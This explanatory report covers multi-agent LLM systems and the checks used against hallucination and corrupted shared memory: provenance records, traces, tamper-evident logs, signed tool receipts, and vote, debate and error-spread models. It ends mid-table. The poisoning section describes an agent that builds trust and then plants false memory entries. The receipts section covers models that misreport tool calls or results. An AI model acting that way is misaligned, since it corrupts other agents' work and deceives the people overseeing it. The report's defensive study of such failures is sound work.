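# Provenance Tracking and Cross-Agent Validation Against Hallucination and Corrupted Memory in Multi-Agent Systems

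## What agents share and how their claims are checked

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that divide up a task and pass their results to one another. Each agent is a language model that acts in steps, using tools such as web search, a memory, or messages from other agents. Developers build these systems for work that one agent would do slowly or that involves more text than one model can hold at a time. Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce statements that are false or that the evidence in front of them does not support. A person reading a single model's answer may notice such a statement, but in a multi-agent system the first reader is usually another agent, which may take it as a premise, act on it, or save it where other agents will find it.

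Developers use five main checks against hallucination and corrupted memory: logs of what each agent did, records of where a claim came from, citations, reports of uncertainty, and agents that examine one another's claims. The errors each check can catch depend on how the agents share information.

### Messages, coordinators and shared memory

The simplest arrangement is a chain, in which each agent finishes its part and sends the result as a message to the next agent, which works from that message. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, explain that agents have to compress what they know into these messages, which loses detail. For example, the next agent receives a sentence but not the table it was based on.

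Other systems put a lead agent in charge of several helpers. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one in commercial use. The lead agent writes a plan and saves it to memory, because the system truncates the agent's working text once it passes 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). It then starts helpers, which search in parallel and send back findings. The lead agent combines the findings, decides whether to start more helpers, and then passes everything to a separate citation agent, which looks for the exact places in the documents that the report should cite. Relaying findings through many agents still distorts them, so Anthropic recommends that helpers save some of their outputs as files and send the lead agent only a reference.

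A coordinator can also check helpers' claims, provided that it compares what they send. Kim and colleagues ran 260 configurations with the same tools, prompts and computing budget. In "independent" systems, an aggregator merely joined the helpers' outputs, while in "centralized" systems a coordinator reviewed them. By one measure, the independent systems amplified errors 17.2 times and the centralized ones 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the tokens in the logs, how much extra work coordination failures cause, and do not count wrong answers. The rate of failed tasks in the multi-agent systems was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent, so by this measure a coordinator has far less room to make a difference.

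Agents can also communicate without addressing one another, through a shared memory that several agents write to and later read from. An agent writes an entry as ordinary text, which the store commonly turns into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. When an agent later sends a query, the store returns the entries whose vectors are closest to the query's. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, describes this design as typical. The returned text then enters the agent's prompt alongside its instructions.

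A claim can be close in meaning to a true one and still be false, and similarity scores are a poor measure of how close two numbers are. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in a store that an agent writes itself, found that its retrieval model, MiniLM, could not distinguish numbers that differ in one digit. In one probe, the model scored three candidate entries between 0.9076 and 0.9143 and ranked the true one last.

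Early multi-agent systems gave each agent a private memory and relied on messages, according to the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025). Later systems added central stores, which reduced duplicated work but became cluttered, had agents competing to write, and lacked access rules. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) classifies designs between fully private and fully shared memory by who may read and write. Some have a private and a shared layer, with a policy that decides where each new item goes, while others have a controller that sets what each agent may see. In *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026) place most real systems between the two extremes. They warn that agents in an uncoordinated pool overwrite one another's entries, read stale ones and work from inconsistent versions of the same fact, and that nobody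 has yet formally defined consistency for such a memory.

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists four ways in which a shared store fails: entries leak to agents that should not see them, outdated entries keep circulating, contradictory entries persist, and the record of where an entry came from is lost. All of these except leaks affect the accuracy of the store.

### A running example

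Suppose a company's annual filing gives revenue growth of 4%. A search agent misreads this as 14% and saves "revenue grew 14%" to the team's shared notes. An analyst agent retrieves the note and extends the trend for three years from revenue of $100 million, which gives a forecast of about $148 million instead of about $112 million. A writer agent then includes both the growth figure and the forecast in the final report and cites the notes.

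*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) names both parts of this failure. A "communication hallucination" occurs when agents pass on wrong information as if it were reliable, and a "memorization hallucination" occurs when an agent assumes its memory is accurate and relies on it without validating the content. In the example, the analyst's trust in the note is understandable, because the note comes from a colleague, covers the right topic and contains a plausible number.

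### Two kinds of hallucination

A statement can fail against the facts or against the evidence. A factual hallucination is a false claim, whatever the source contains. A faithfulness hallucination is a claim that does not agree with the source, whether or not it happens to be true. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) draws the line in these terms, and Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, turn it into two exact rules. Let R be the reference text and c any claim in an answer:

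- By the faithfulness rule, an answer is hallucinated if it contains at least one claim c that R does not support.
- By the factual rule, an answer is hallucinated if it contains at least one claim c that R contradicts, or that is specific (a date, a name, a number) and untrue.

The faithfulness rule and the factual rule give the same result for a correct answer with nothing added, a wrong answer, and a correct answer with a false detail added. They differ on a correct answer with a true detail that is missing from the reference. Such an answer fails under the faithfulness rule but passes under the factual rule.

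In the running example, the search agent's note breaks both rules because the filing contradicts it. The writer's sentence, "revenue grew 14%", is false but faithful to the notes, which are all the writer has. A checker that compared each agent's output only with that agent's own input would therefore flag the search agent's note but pass the output of every agent downstream. If the writer correctly added from its training that the company's head office is in Rotterdam, the same checker would flag the addition as an unsupported claim, meaning one that the available evidence does not support, whether or not it is true.

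Researchers disagree about what counts as hallucination. In *HalluLens*, a benchmark from Meta, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) limit the term to text that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data, and treat factual error as a separate problem. In one of their examples, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, which is out of date but not a hallucination. In another, a model is given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and answers "Paris", which is correct but counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the input. Common usage covers both inconsistency and factual error. As *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out, comparing results across benchmarks therefore partly means comparing definitions.

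### Contamination and poisoning

Contamination is the presence of false entries in a memory, whatever their cause. Poisoning is contamination that an attacker causes deliberately. The misread 14% is contamination but not poisoning. The same note would be poisoning if a rival had planted the figure on a web page, hoping the search agent would save it.

The terminology for corrupted memory also varies. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agent security, uses "memory contamination" for malicious entries. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) reports the security organisation OWASP's definition of poisoning as persistent corruption of agent memory that influences future decisions. This definition does not mention intent. The paper then distinguishes three routes: a malicious agent writes false entries directly, an honest agent stores harmful content it read from an outside source, or an agent earns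 trust through a long period of good behaviour and then begins to plant false entries.

Rereading the source exposes an honest mistake, but it may not expose an entry planted by an attacker, who may have written the source too. *AgentCanary* found that many agents appear to trust whatever they retrieve from memory and do not validate it again, so either kind of entry can go unnoticed.

### Where each check could stop the error

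A log, or trace, records the messages, tool calls, memory reads and writes, and outputs of a run. In the example, it would contain both the text of the filing and the search agent's note, so anyone who compared them would see that 4% in the filing had become 14% in the note.

A provenance record is a structured account of where a claim came from, what it derives from and who passed it on. If the note had one attached, the analyst could open the original passage before building on it. If the error came to light later, the record would also show that the forecast and the report relied on the note. This would allow a rollback, which removes the false claim and everything derived from it.

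A citation requirement helps only if it specifies the right kind of source. The writer has already cited the notes, and the notes do contain the figure. If the writer had to cite the filing itself, the writer or a checker would go to a page that shows 4%.

With uncertainty reporting, the search agent would state its confidence in its figure, and a low score could hold the note back for review. If the agent misread a table but reported high confidence, the error would get through.

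In cross-checking, a second agent examines the claim. If that agent reads the filing, it has a good chance of finding the mistake, unless it misreads the table in the same way (a correlated error). If it reads only the notes, it will confirm the 14%.

### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

Two numbers describe how well a check works. The catch rate is the share of false claims it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true claims it flags. Neither means much alone, since a check that flagged every claim would have a perfect catch rate.

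Suppose a check runs on 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. It flags 80 of the false claims and 45 of the 900 true ones, so its catch rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 5%. Of its 125 flags, 80 (64%) are correct. The other 875 claims pass, and 20 of them are false. The share of false claims has fallen from 10% to about 2.3% among the claims that pass, but the 20 remaining false claims now look verified. If the check serves as an admission gate, a rule that decides whether a new entry may enter memory, the team also loses the 45 flagged true claims or has to check them again.

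Real checks vary widely on these two numbers. Valjakka and colleagues had a person label 900 question-and-answer pairs as factually correct or not, then had language models and other programs label the same answers. The person marked 401 answers as hallucinated and 499 as sound. The published error counts give the following rates.

| Check, and the rule in its instructions | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Flags that are right |
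|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness rule | 99% | 76% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4, factual rule | 88% | 15% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness rule | 89% | 17% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual rule | 86% | 11% | 86% |
| Llama-3-8B, factual rule | 35% | 5% | 84% |
| Entailment program, strict setting | 99% | 94% | 46% |

The entailment program is an older kind of model that tests only whether the reference implies the answer. Llama-3-8B is a small open model, and a third of the answers it judged were its own.

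The choice of rule affected GPT-5.4's verdicts more than a change of model would have. Under the faithfulness rule, it flagged three quarters of the sound answers, largely because they contained something missing from the short reference. When the researchers removed such additions from answers judged under that rule, the false-alarm rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. Some of the apparent errors therefore occur because the rule tests whether an answer stays within the reference, not whether it is sound. Where agents are supposed to stick to their documents, the faithfulness rule may be the right one, and many of these false alarms would be correct detections.

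The last column also depends on how common false claims are. Nearly half the answers in this sample were wrong, which raises the figure for every check. If GPT-5.4 with the factual rule kept the same rates on the 1,000 claims above, where only one in ten is false, it would flag about 88 false claims and 137 true ones, so only 39% of its flags would be right.

### Auditable is not accurate

A system is auditable if someone can reconstruct how it arrived at an output, and accurate if the output is true. An auditable system can still be inaccurate, as the running example shows. A flawless record would show that the search agent opened the filing and wrote the note, the analyst read the note and produced the forecast, and the writer read the note and the forecast and cited the note. The growth figure would still be wrong, even though the record and the citation are correct.

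*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, explains the gap by separating influence from support. Evidence influences a claim if it helped produce the claim, and supports a claim if it gives reason to believe it. The false note influenced the forecast but did not support it. Software can record much of the influence automatically, such as which agent read which entry. To establish support, a person or a model has to compare the contents of the evidence and the claim, and that judgement can be mistaken. The survey ranks an agent's own declaration, such as a citation it generated, as the weakest kind of record, because the cited passage may not support the claim.

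A log detects no errors by itself, so its value depends on how others use it. After Anthropic added full tracing to its research system, its engineers could find out whether agents were missing obvious information because of bad queries, poor sources or failing tools, and fix the cause. To protect privacy, the company also monitors patterns of decisions and interactions without looking at the contents of individual conversations. This monitoring can reveal a search that keeps failing, but it would not reveal that an agent had found the right page and misread it.

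## Specifications for logs and provenance records

The standard vocabulary for provenance predates AI agents and comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. According to the metadata organisation Dublin Core, W3C began collecting use cases in 2009 and published twelve provenance documents on 30 April 2013. One of them, *PROV-DM* (2013), defines the data model that later designs for agents extend.

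### The PROV data model

PROV describes how a thing came about with three types of node. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a web page or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or a program. Seven core relations connect them:

- `used`: an activity began to use an entity.
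- `wasGeneratedBy`: an entity came out of an activity.
- `wasInformedBy`: one activity used something that another produced, which the record leaves unnamed.
- `wasDerivedFrom`: one entity is a transformation or update of another, or builds on it.
- `wasAttributedTo`: an entity is the work of an agent.
- `wasAssociatedWith`: an agent had a role in an activity.
- `actedOnBehalfOf`: one agent worked for another, which keeps some of the responsibility.

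If an agent overwrites a memory entry, the new text counts as a second entity, which PROV can link to the first as a revision.

An output does not necessarily derive from everything used to produce it. For example, a painter may mix a paint that never reaches the canvas. The activity used that paint, but the painting does not derive from it. W3C does not specify how to establish that a derivation took place. If an agent has twenty passages in its prompt, the log lists all twenty as used, and someone still has to work out which ones the answer came from.

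### The record of the false figure

In PROV's notation, the record for the misread growth figure has three steps. First, the search agent reads the filing and saves its note:

```
entity(note, [ex:text="revenue grew 14%"])
used(read, filing)
wasGeneratedBy(note, read)
wasDerivedFrom(note, filing)
wasAssociatedWith(read, search_agent)
```

Then the analyst retrieves the note and extends the trend:

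```
used(extrapolate, note)
wasGeneratedBy(forecast, extrapolate)
wasDerivedFrom(forecast, note)
wasAssociatedWith(extrapolate, analyst)
```

Finally, the writer puts both figures in the report:

```
used(compose, note)
used(compose, forecast)
wasGeneratedBy(report, compose)
wasDerivedFrom(report, note)
wasDerivedFrom(report, forecast)
wasAssociatedWith(compose, writer)
```

A reader can follow the derivations back from the report to the filing, and forward from the note to everything that needs correcting. None of these lines shows the error. Even the one that derives the note from the filing is true, since a misreading is still a transformation of the text. The figure of 4% does not appear in any of them. An engineer could add the original passage as an attribute so that a reader could compare the two numbers, but PROV has no relation for stating that one text supports or contradicts another.

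Automatic validation would not catch the misreading either. De Nies (2013) explains in *Constraints of the PROV Data Model* that validation ensures that a record represents a consistent history. A validator could reject a record in which the analyst used the note before the search agent wrote it, but the misreading does not break any constraint of this kind.

PROV can also describe where a provenance record itself came from. It does this with bundles, which are named sets of provenance statements. PROV treats each bundle as an entity, so a bundle can have its own author and date. A reader can then tell whether an account of an agent's sources came from the agent or from the surrounding software.

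### Traces of agent runs

OpenTelemetry is an open standard that engineers use to follow a request through many programs. It records a run as a trace made up of spans, one for each operation. A span holds the operation's name, its start and end times, descriptive attributes and a pointer to the operation that called it. In the running example, the span for the search agent's work would contain one span for opening the filing and another for saving the note. Both operations succeeded, so neither span would show a fault. Spans are nested by which operation called which, regardless of what content passes between them. If the analyst ran a week later, its work would normally be in a separate trace, linked to the first only if both traces included an identifier for the note.

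*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) brings agents' activity into a PROV graph by adding types for AI agents, tool executions, model calls, prompts and responses. Each model call uses a prompt and a model and generates a response, which is attributed to the agent. Each tool execution links to the model calls that informed it. Developers mark each tool with a line of code and put a wrapper around the model, and the software captures inputs and outputs during the run. For the search agent, the record would hold the prompt containing the filing's text and the response containing "14%", which is enough for a reader to find the mistake.

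The demonstration concerns a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a physics model explores possible settings, an analysis routine scores them, and an agent using GPT-4o picks one. Each choice is an input to the next, so one early error could spread through thousands of layers. Souza and colleagues show five queries, which retrieve a decision's full history, the options and reasoning behind it, the prompt and response, its later effects, and the origin and spread of erroneous data.

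The paper calls this evaluation preliminary. The queries ran on a workflow that mimics the planned one, whose live link between sensors and simulation was still under development. The paper reports no catch rate, and the queries about errors start from a decision already identified as faulty. A separate test would be needed to measure how often such records lead an investigator to the true cause of a failure.

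### A run as a typed graph

The survey by Wang and colleagues represents a run as a graph with two kinds of node. Evidence units, such as documents, memory entries, messages and claims, have content that can be compared with other content. Execution units, such as searches and memory writes, are events with an actor and a time interval. A single log line often contains both a tool call (an execution unit) and its result (an evidence unit), so the graph splits it into two nodes.

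Nine relations connect the nodes. Use, Generate and Derive have the same meaning as in PROV. Update, Trigger, Depend-on and Invalidate are stricter versions of PROV relations. Support and Contradict are new, since PROV has no relations that compare contents.

| Relation | Holds when | How to establish it | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | the software supplied an item to a step | log | the forecasting step received the note |
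| Generate | a step produced an item | log | the forecasting step produced the forecast |
| Update | a new version replaces an old one in the same location | log if the store keeps versions, otherwise inference | a corrected note overwrites the false one |
| Trigger | something caused a step to happen at all | log if the software starts steps on events, otherwise a rerun | saving the note starts the analyst |
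| Depend-on | a step would have gone differently without something | reruns, or tracking of information flow | with 4% in the note, the forecast would be $112 million |
| Derive | one content is a transformation of another | comparison, or the agent's own declaration | the note comes from the filing |
| Support | one content, taken as given, sufficiently justifies another | judgement, or the agent's own declaration | the filing supports "revenue grew 4%" |
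| Contradict | two contents cannot both be true of the same time | judgement, or the agent's own declaration | the filing has 4%, the note 14% |
| Invalidate | later evidence of at least equal authority makes an item unusable | judgement, or the agent's own declaration | a fresh reading of the filing rules out the note |

To find out whether a passage influenced a step, an engineer has to remove or change the passage and rerun the step, or track how information flows through the system. More detailed logging does not establish whether the step depended on the passage or whether the passage supports the step's output. A step may use ten passages but depend on only one. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend step-level logging, with the rest of the budget spent on reruns and on people who judge support under a fixed protocol. An agent's written reasoning cannot replace these checks, because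 a model can cite a passage it did not use or act on a memory it does not mention.

If a tool's output changes an agent's decision but does not justify its final claim, the record should contain Use and Depend-on but not Support. The survey counts evidence as Support if taking it as given raises the justification for the claim above a threshold that the annotators fixed in advance. Applied literally, this test means that the false note in the running example supports the writer's sentence "revenue grew 14%", because anyone who takes the note as given has good reason to accept the sentence, even though a false note is not actually a good reason to believe it. The error is between the filing and the note, because the note was derived from the filing but the filing does not support it.

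The survey's definition of a citation error has the same weakness. For a document d and a claim c:

citation error = Cited(d, c) and not Supported(d, c)

"Cited" means the agent asserted the support, and "Supported" means a judge confirmed it. By this definition, the writer did not err in citing the notes, even though the sentence is false.

The survey reduces the full graph to a smaller evidence view, which keeps the Support, Contradict, Invalidate and Derive relations and drops those that describe causes and procedure. The view adds a "candidate" link where content flowed from a piece of evidence to a claim but nobody has recorded whether the evidence supports or invalidates the claim. In the example, a candidate link could run from the filing to the growth figure in the report, so a reviewer would know exactly which two texts to compare. The view cannot replace the full record, because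 different runs can produce the same view.

### How the survey chose its works, and what it found missing

Wang and colleagues began with fifteen well-known works and followed citations backward and forward until they found nothing new that met their criteria. A work qualified if it recorded, related or evaluated the intermediate products of a run, used them to constrain the run, or provided a foundation for such work. The resulting 71 works are 51 peer-reviewed papers, 17 unrefereed preprints and three standards or specifications.

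With this method, the survey's coverage depends on its starting points, so a system missing from its tables may still exist. The researchers screened and coded the works without an independent second coder, so the survey has no measure of agreement between coders. The preprints are concentrated in monitoring and runtime enforcement, where the survey also finds the most pronounced gaps.

Few systems combine detailed provenance with several purposes, such as checking claims, debugging, audit and recovery. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the survey's main table records only each system's primary purpose. All the memory systems reviewed at least partially support tracking writes and retrievals, but none fully supports handling conflicts or verifying entries against evidence. Security tools that observe memory from outside provide the fuller mechanisms, but their findings do not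 persist beyond the session.

Second, none of the 25 benchmarks in the survey's catalogue covers the whole chain from evidence through memory and claims to recovery. Neither of the two memory benchmarks tests whether a memory entry can be traced to its source, and no benchmark tests whether provenance helps a system repair a run. Scoring is difficult partly because one run can have several defensible graphs, since annotators may disagree about whether an unnecessary passage counts as a dependency. A score against a single "correct" graph would partly measure that disagreement.

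The third gap is protection against later changes to the log. The descriptions of the monitoring and provenance systems in the survey, including PROV-AGENT, do not mention signatures or other ways to detect an edited trace. This is acceptable when engineers debug their own system, but an outside auditor has to trust whoever holds the log.

### Tamper-evident logs

A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect changes after the fact. One common design is a hash chain. A hash function H turns a text of any length into a short code, and changing a single character gives a different code. If mᵢ is the i-th log entry, the log stores

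hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, mᵢ)

with each entry. Editing or deleting an entry breaks the chain from that point on. The operator could still recompute the whole chain, so an outside party needs to hold a copy of a recent hash.

Traces often contain private data, so they are hard to disclose in full to an auditor. Wang and colleagues suggest that committing only to the trace's nodes, links and order may be enough to expose deletions and reordering without revealing the contents. They also warn that such protection is not evidence of correctness. In the running example, an intact chain would show that nobody altered "14%" after the search agent wrote it, but not that the figure is correct.

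### Signed tool receipts

Receipts address a different problem, in which the model itself misreports what its tools did. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, has the surrounding software carry out every tool call and write a signed receipt for it. The receipt holds an identifier, the tool's name, hashes of the input and the raw output, the number of results, some extracted facts and the time. The signature is

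σ = HMAC_K(identifier, tool name, H(input), H(output), time)

where HMAC is a standard function that computes a code from a message and a secret key K. The model never sees K, so it cannot make a valid receipt for a call that did not happen. Whoever runs the software does hold K, so the receipts protect against the model and not against a dishonest operator. The printed formula also leaves out the number of results, although the paper claims that changing this number would invalidate the signature.

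The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, writes its answer, and tags each claim as direct output, inference, comparison, outside source, absence or ungrounded. For a claim of direct output, the checker looks up the receipt, verifies its signature and compares the claim with the stored count and facts. For an inference, it checks that the premises appear among the stored facts. For a claim of absence, it checks that the result count is zero. Between 85% and 92% of answers included the tags, depending on the model, and the checker treats untagged answers as ungrounded.

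Basu tested the method on 1,800 simulated responses in four languages, 1,200 of them with an inserted error. Each type of error appeared 200 times.

| Inserted error | What the checker compares | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | the cited identifier with the stored receipts | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | the claim with the result count | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | the claim with the extracted facts | 89.1% |
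| Wrong count | the claim with the result count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as fact | the model's tag and the extracted facts | 82.3% |
| Web source the agent never fetched | the cited address with a fresh fetch | 78.4% |

The paper reports an overall catch rate of 91% and a false-alarm rate of 4% on clean responses, adding about 12 milliseconds per response and no extra model call. Asking the model twice and flagging differences caught 45% with 12% false alarms, and took three to five seconds longer. However, the overall catch rate doesn't match the results by error type. The six types are equally common, so the overall rate should equal their average, which is about 87%. The results by language do average about 91%, so the paper's two breakdowns of the same 1,200 errors disagree. The paper is also a preprint by a single author. The test's designer inserted the errors, and real mistakes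 may be subtler.

A receipt certifies what the tool returned, so an agent can misread the result and still have a genuine receipt. When the search agent opens the filing, the receipt correctly records the document and the time. The checker catches the incorrect 14% figure only if the software has extracted and stored "revenue growth: 4%" as a fact. Extracting facts is easy for an email search, which returns a sender and a subject in fixed fields, and much harder for a long filing full of tables. Basu acknowledges that a receipt may miss a misleading paraphrase and that the method does not test whether a tool's data are correct.

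Shared memory makes this worse. When the analyst retrieves the note, the receipt records that the memory tool returned "revenue grew 14%". If the analyst repeats the figure, its claim matches the receipt and passes as verified, even if the note is wrong.

The zero-knowledge proofs in the paper's title show cryptographically that a particular model computed a given output. They have the same limitation, because a valid proof doesn't show that the output is true. They also take minutes per query.

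### Logging duties in EU law

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include tools for ranking job applicants but probably not the research team in the running example. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications, to monitor the system once it is on the market, and to monitor its operation by the organisations that use it. The article prescribes minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 does not mention support for individual claims or protection against tampering.

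These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

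## Mathematical models of spreading error and misleading agreement

Logs and provenance records show where a claim came from, but a person or another agent still has to judge whether it is true. Developers often add agents to vote on a claim or discuss it until they agree. How much this helps depends on how often the agents make the same mistake, and simple probability models can describe this relationship exactly. Related models describe how false claims spread between agents and accumulate in memory.

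### Votes among checkers

Suppose five checkers each judge whether a claim is true or false, and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.942

The terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five are right.

Now suppose that on half the questions the five checkers are either all right (80% of the time) or all wrong (20%). This could happen if they are copies of one model and a confusing table misleads them all. On those questions the vote is no more accurate than a single checker, so overall the majority is right 0.5 × 94.2% + 0.5 × 80% = 87.1% of the time.

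Unanimous verdicts lose much more reliability. Five independent checkers are all correct 32.8% of the time and all wrong 0.03% of the time, so about one unanimous verdict in 1,000 is wrong. With the shared draws, they are all correct 56.4% of the time and all wrong 10.0% of the time, so 15% of unanimous verdicts are wrong. The checkers also agree unanimously twice as often, which makes their verdicts look more reliable even though they are less reliable.

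The same figures give catch rates and false-alarm rates if the checkers are equally accurate on true and false claims. Among 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, an independent panel flags about 94 false claims and 52 true ones, so 64% of its flags are right. The panel with shared draws flags about 87 false claims and 116 true ones, so only 43% of its flags are right.

A common summary of shared error is the effective number of checkers. Let n checkers give scores with the same variance σ², and let r be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, whereas the average of m independent checkers has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

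effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

In the example, r is 0.5 because the checkers share a draw on half the questions, so five checkers count as about 1.7 independent checkers. The effective number stays below 1/r, which is 2 here, however many checkers the team adds. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* applies the same formula to its own experiments, where 45 runs that shared nine random seeds carried about as much information as 12 independent runs.

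The formula describes the variance of an average, not the accuracy of a majority, and two panels with the same r can vote very differently. Suppose every checker gets two thirds of the questions right because they are easy, and each independently has a 40% chance of being right on the remaining third. Each checker is still right 80% of the time overall, and r is still 0.5. But the majority is right on only 31.7% of the hard questions, so the panel's overall accuracy is 77.2%, worse than a single checker's. Accuracy would fall towards 66.7% as the panel grew, because a larger vote picks the most likely answer more reliably, and on hard questions that answer is wrong.

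Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove general lower bounds on the accuracy of a vote. For N independent agents, each right with a probability p above one half,

P(majority right) ≥ 1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²)

For five agents at 80%, this guarantees only 59%, far below the exact 94.2%, but the bound approaches 100% as N grows. With K possible answers, the right one only has to be the most likely. If its probability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ, and N is larger than K/Δ², then

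P(vote right) ≥ 1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²)

If each agent has a 40% chance of choosing the right answer and a 20% chance of choosing each of three wrong ones, the bound applies above 100 agents and reaches 99% at 1,000. Both bounds require the agents to answer independently, and neither applies when a wrong answer is the most likely one.

### Debate without new evidence

In a debate, agents answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again, usually for a few rounds before a final vote. Choi and colleagues represent an agent's belief as a weight for each possible answer (formally, the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution). The agent gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for each time that answer was given by itself or an agent it is connected to.

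Let A be the agent's total weight, p the share on the correct answer, and m the number of answers it reads. If the agents it reads also have an average belief of p, it can expect mp correct answers among them. Its expected belief after the round is then

(pA + mp) / (A + m) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. A particular debate may move an agent towards the truth or away from it, but these movements cancel out on average.

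For example, suppose five identical agents all read one another, and each starts with a weight of 4 on the right answer and 1 on the wrong one, so each is right 80% of the time. If all five answer correctly in the first round, every agent's belief in the right answer rises to 90%. If only two do, it falls to 60%. The average over all possible outcomes stays at 80%.

The final vote can still get worse, because the agents' errors are correlated once they have all read the same answers. In this example, the vote is right 94.2% of the time before the debate and 92.0% of the time after one round. The chance that all five agree on the wrong answer rises from 0.03% to 0.14%.

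The model's most important assumption is that right and wrong answers carry the same weight. Its agents count answers without assessing the reasons behind them or looking anything up. If correct arguments persuade more often than incorrect ones, expected correctness can rise. Choi and colleagues show how large the gain can be by using the answer key to freeze any agent that gives a correct answer. On formal-logic questions, this raised accuracy after five rounds from 50.0% to 68.3%. No real system has the answer key, but an agent that opens a source, such as the filing in the running example, has some of the same advantage.

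The proof also requires that each agent's belief match the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds when identical agents all read one another, but it can fail in a line of three agents, where the two at the ends read only the middle one. An agent whose neighbours have a different average belief moves towards that average, whether or not it is closer to the truth. For agents with different beliefs, the martingale result holds for the team's pooled belief if the agents all read one another and have the same total weight. The analysis covers debates in which all agents answer at once, and Choi and colleagues leave sequential debates and those with a summarising agent to later work.

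Measured accuracy only partly fits the martingale model. With five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the agents' average accuracy on medical questions stayed at about 80% over five rounds. On formal logic it fell in every round, from 49.4% to 40.5%. Copies of another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, improved from 63.4% to 69.8% on arithmetic between the first two rounds. Choi and colleagues describe the curves as essentially flat, but changes of this size suggest that accuracy drifts up or down in some debates. The martingale is therefore better used as a baseline, and any benefit of debate has to be shown against it.

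### Spread through a network of agents

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model a false claim in the way epidemiologists model an infection. An agent adopts the claim if it asserts it or relies on it as a premise. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim by round t, and let aᵢⱼ be 1 if agent i reads agent j and 0 otherwise. The model has two rates:

- β, the adoption rate, is the probability that reading one agent that holds the claim leads the reader to adopt it in that round.
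- δ, the correction rate, is the probability that an agent drops the claim in a given round, for whatever reason.

The chance that agent j passes the claim to agent i in a round is βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t), so the chance that it does not is 1 − βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t). If the exposures are independent, the chance that none of them succeeds is the product of these terms over all j, written Πⱼ. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 minus that product. An agent then holds the claim in the next round if it already held it and did not drop it, or if it did not hold it and has now adopted it:

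sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Πⱼ(1 − βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t))]

In the running example, suppose β is 0.92. The analyst reads the false note and adopts the 14% figure with probability 0.92. The writer reads both the note and the analyst's forecast, so the writer avoids the error with probability (1 − 0.92) × (1 − 0.92 × 0.92), or about 0.012, and adopts it 98.8% of the time.

To find out whether a rare false claim will grow, Xie and colleagues simplify the equation for small values of s. The factor 1 − sᵢ(t) is then close to 1, and the bracket is close to β times the sum of the neighbours' probabilities. With the links collected in a matrix A, and I as the identity matrix, the whole system becomes

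s(t+1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA) s(t)

The long-run growth of such a system depends on the spectral radius of A, written ρ(A), which is the largest absolute value among the matrix's eigenvalues. Each round eventually multiplies s by about 1 − δ + βρ(A). This exceeds 1, and the claim grows, when

βρ(A) > δ

In a network of five agents that all read one another, ρ(A) is 4. It is 2 in a star, where four helpers exchange messages only with a central hub. More links give a claim more ways to reach agents that do not yet hold it or have dropped it.

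Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ by planting a random codeword in teams of five agents and counting an agent as infected once its output contained the codeword. They ran each network shape 20 times, with five rounds per run. The table adds each shape's spectral radius, calculated from its links, and gives the typical fit error as the square root of the published mean squared error.

| Network | β | δ | ρ(A) | Is βρ(A) > δ? | Typical error of fit | Agents infected at the end |
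|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | yes (1.34 > 0) | 3 points | 100% |
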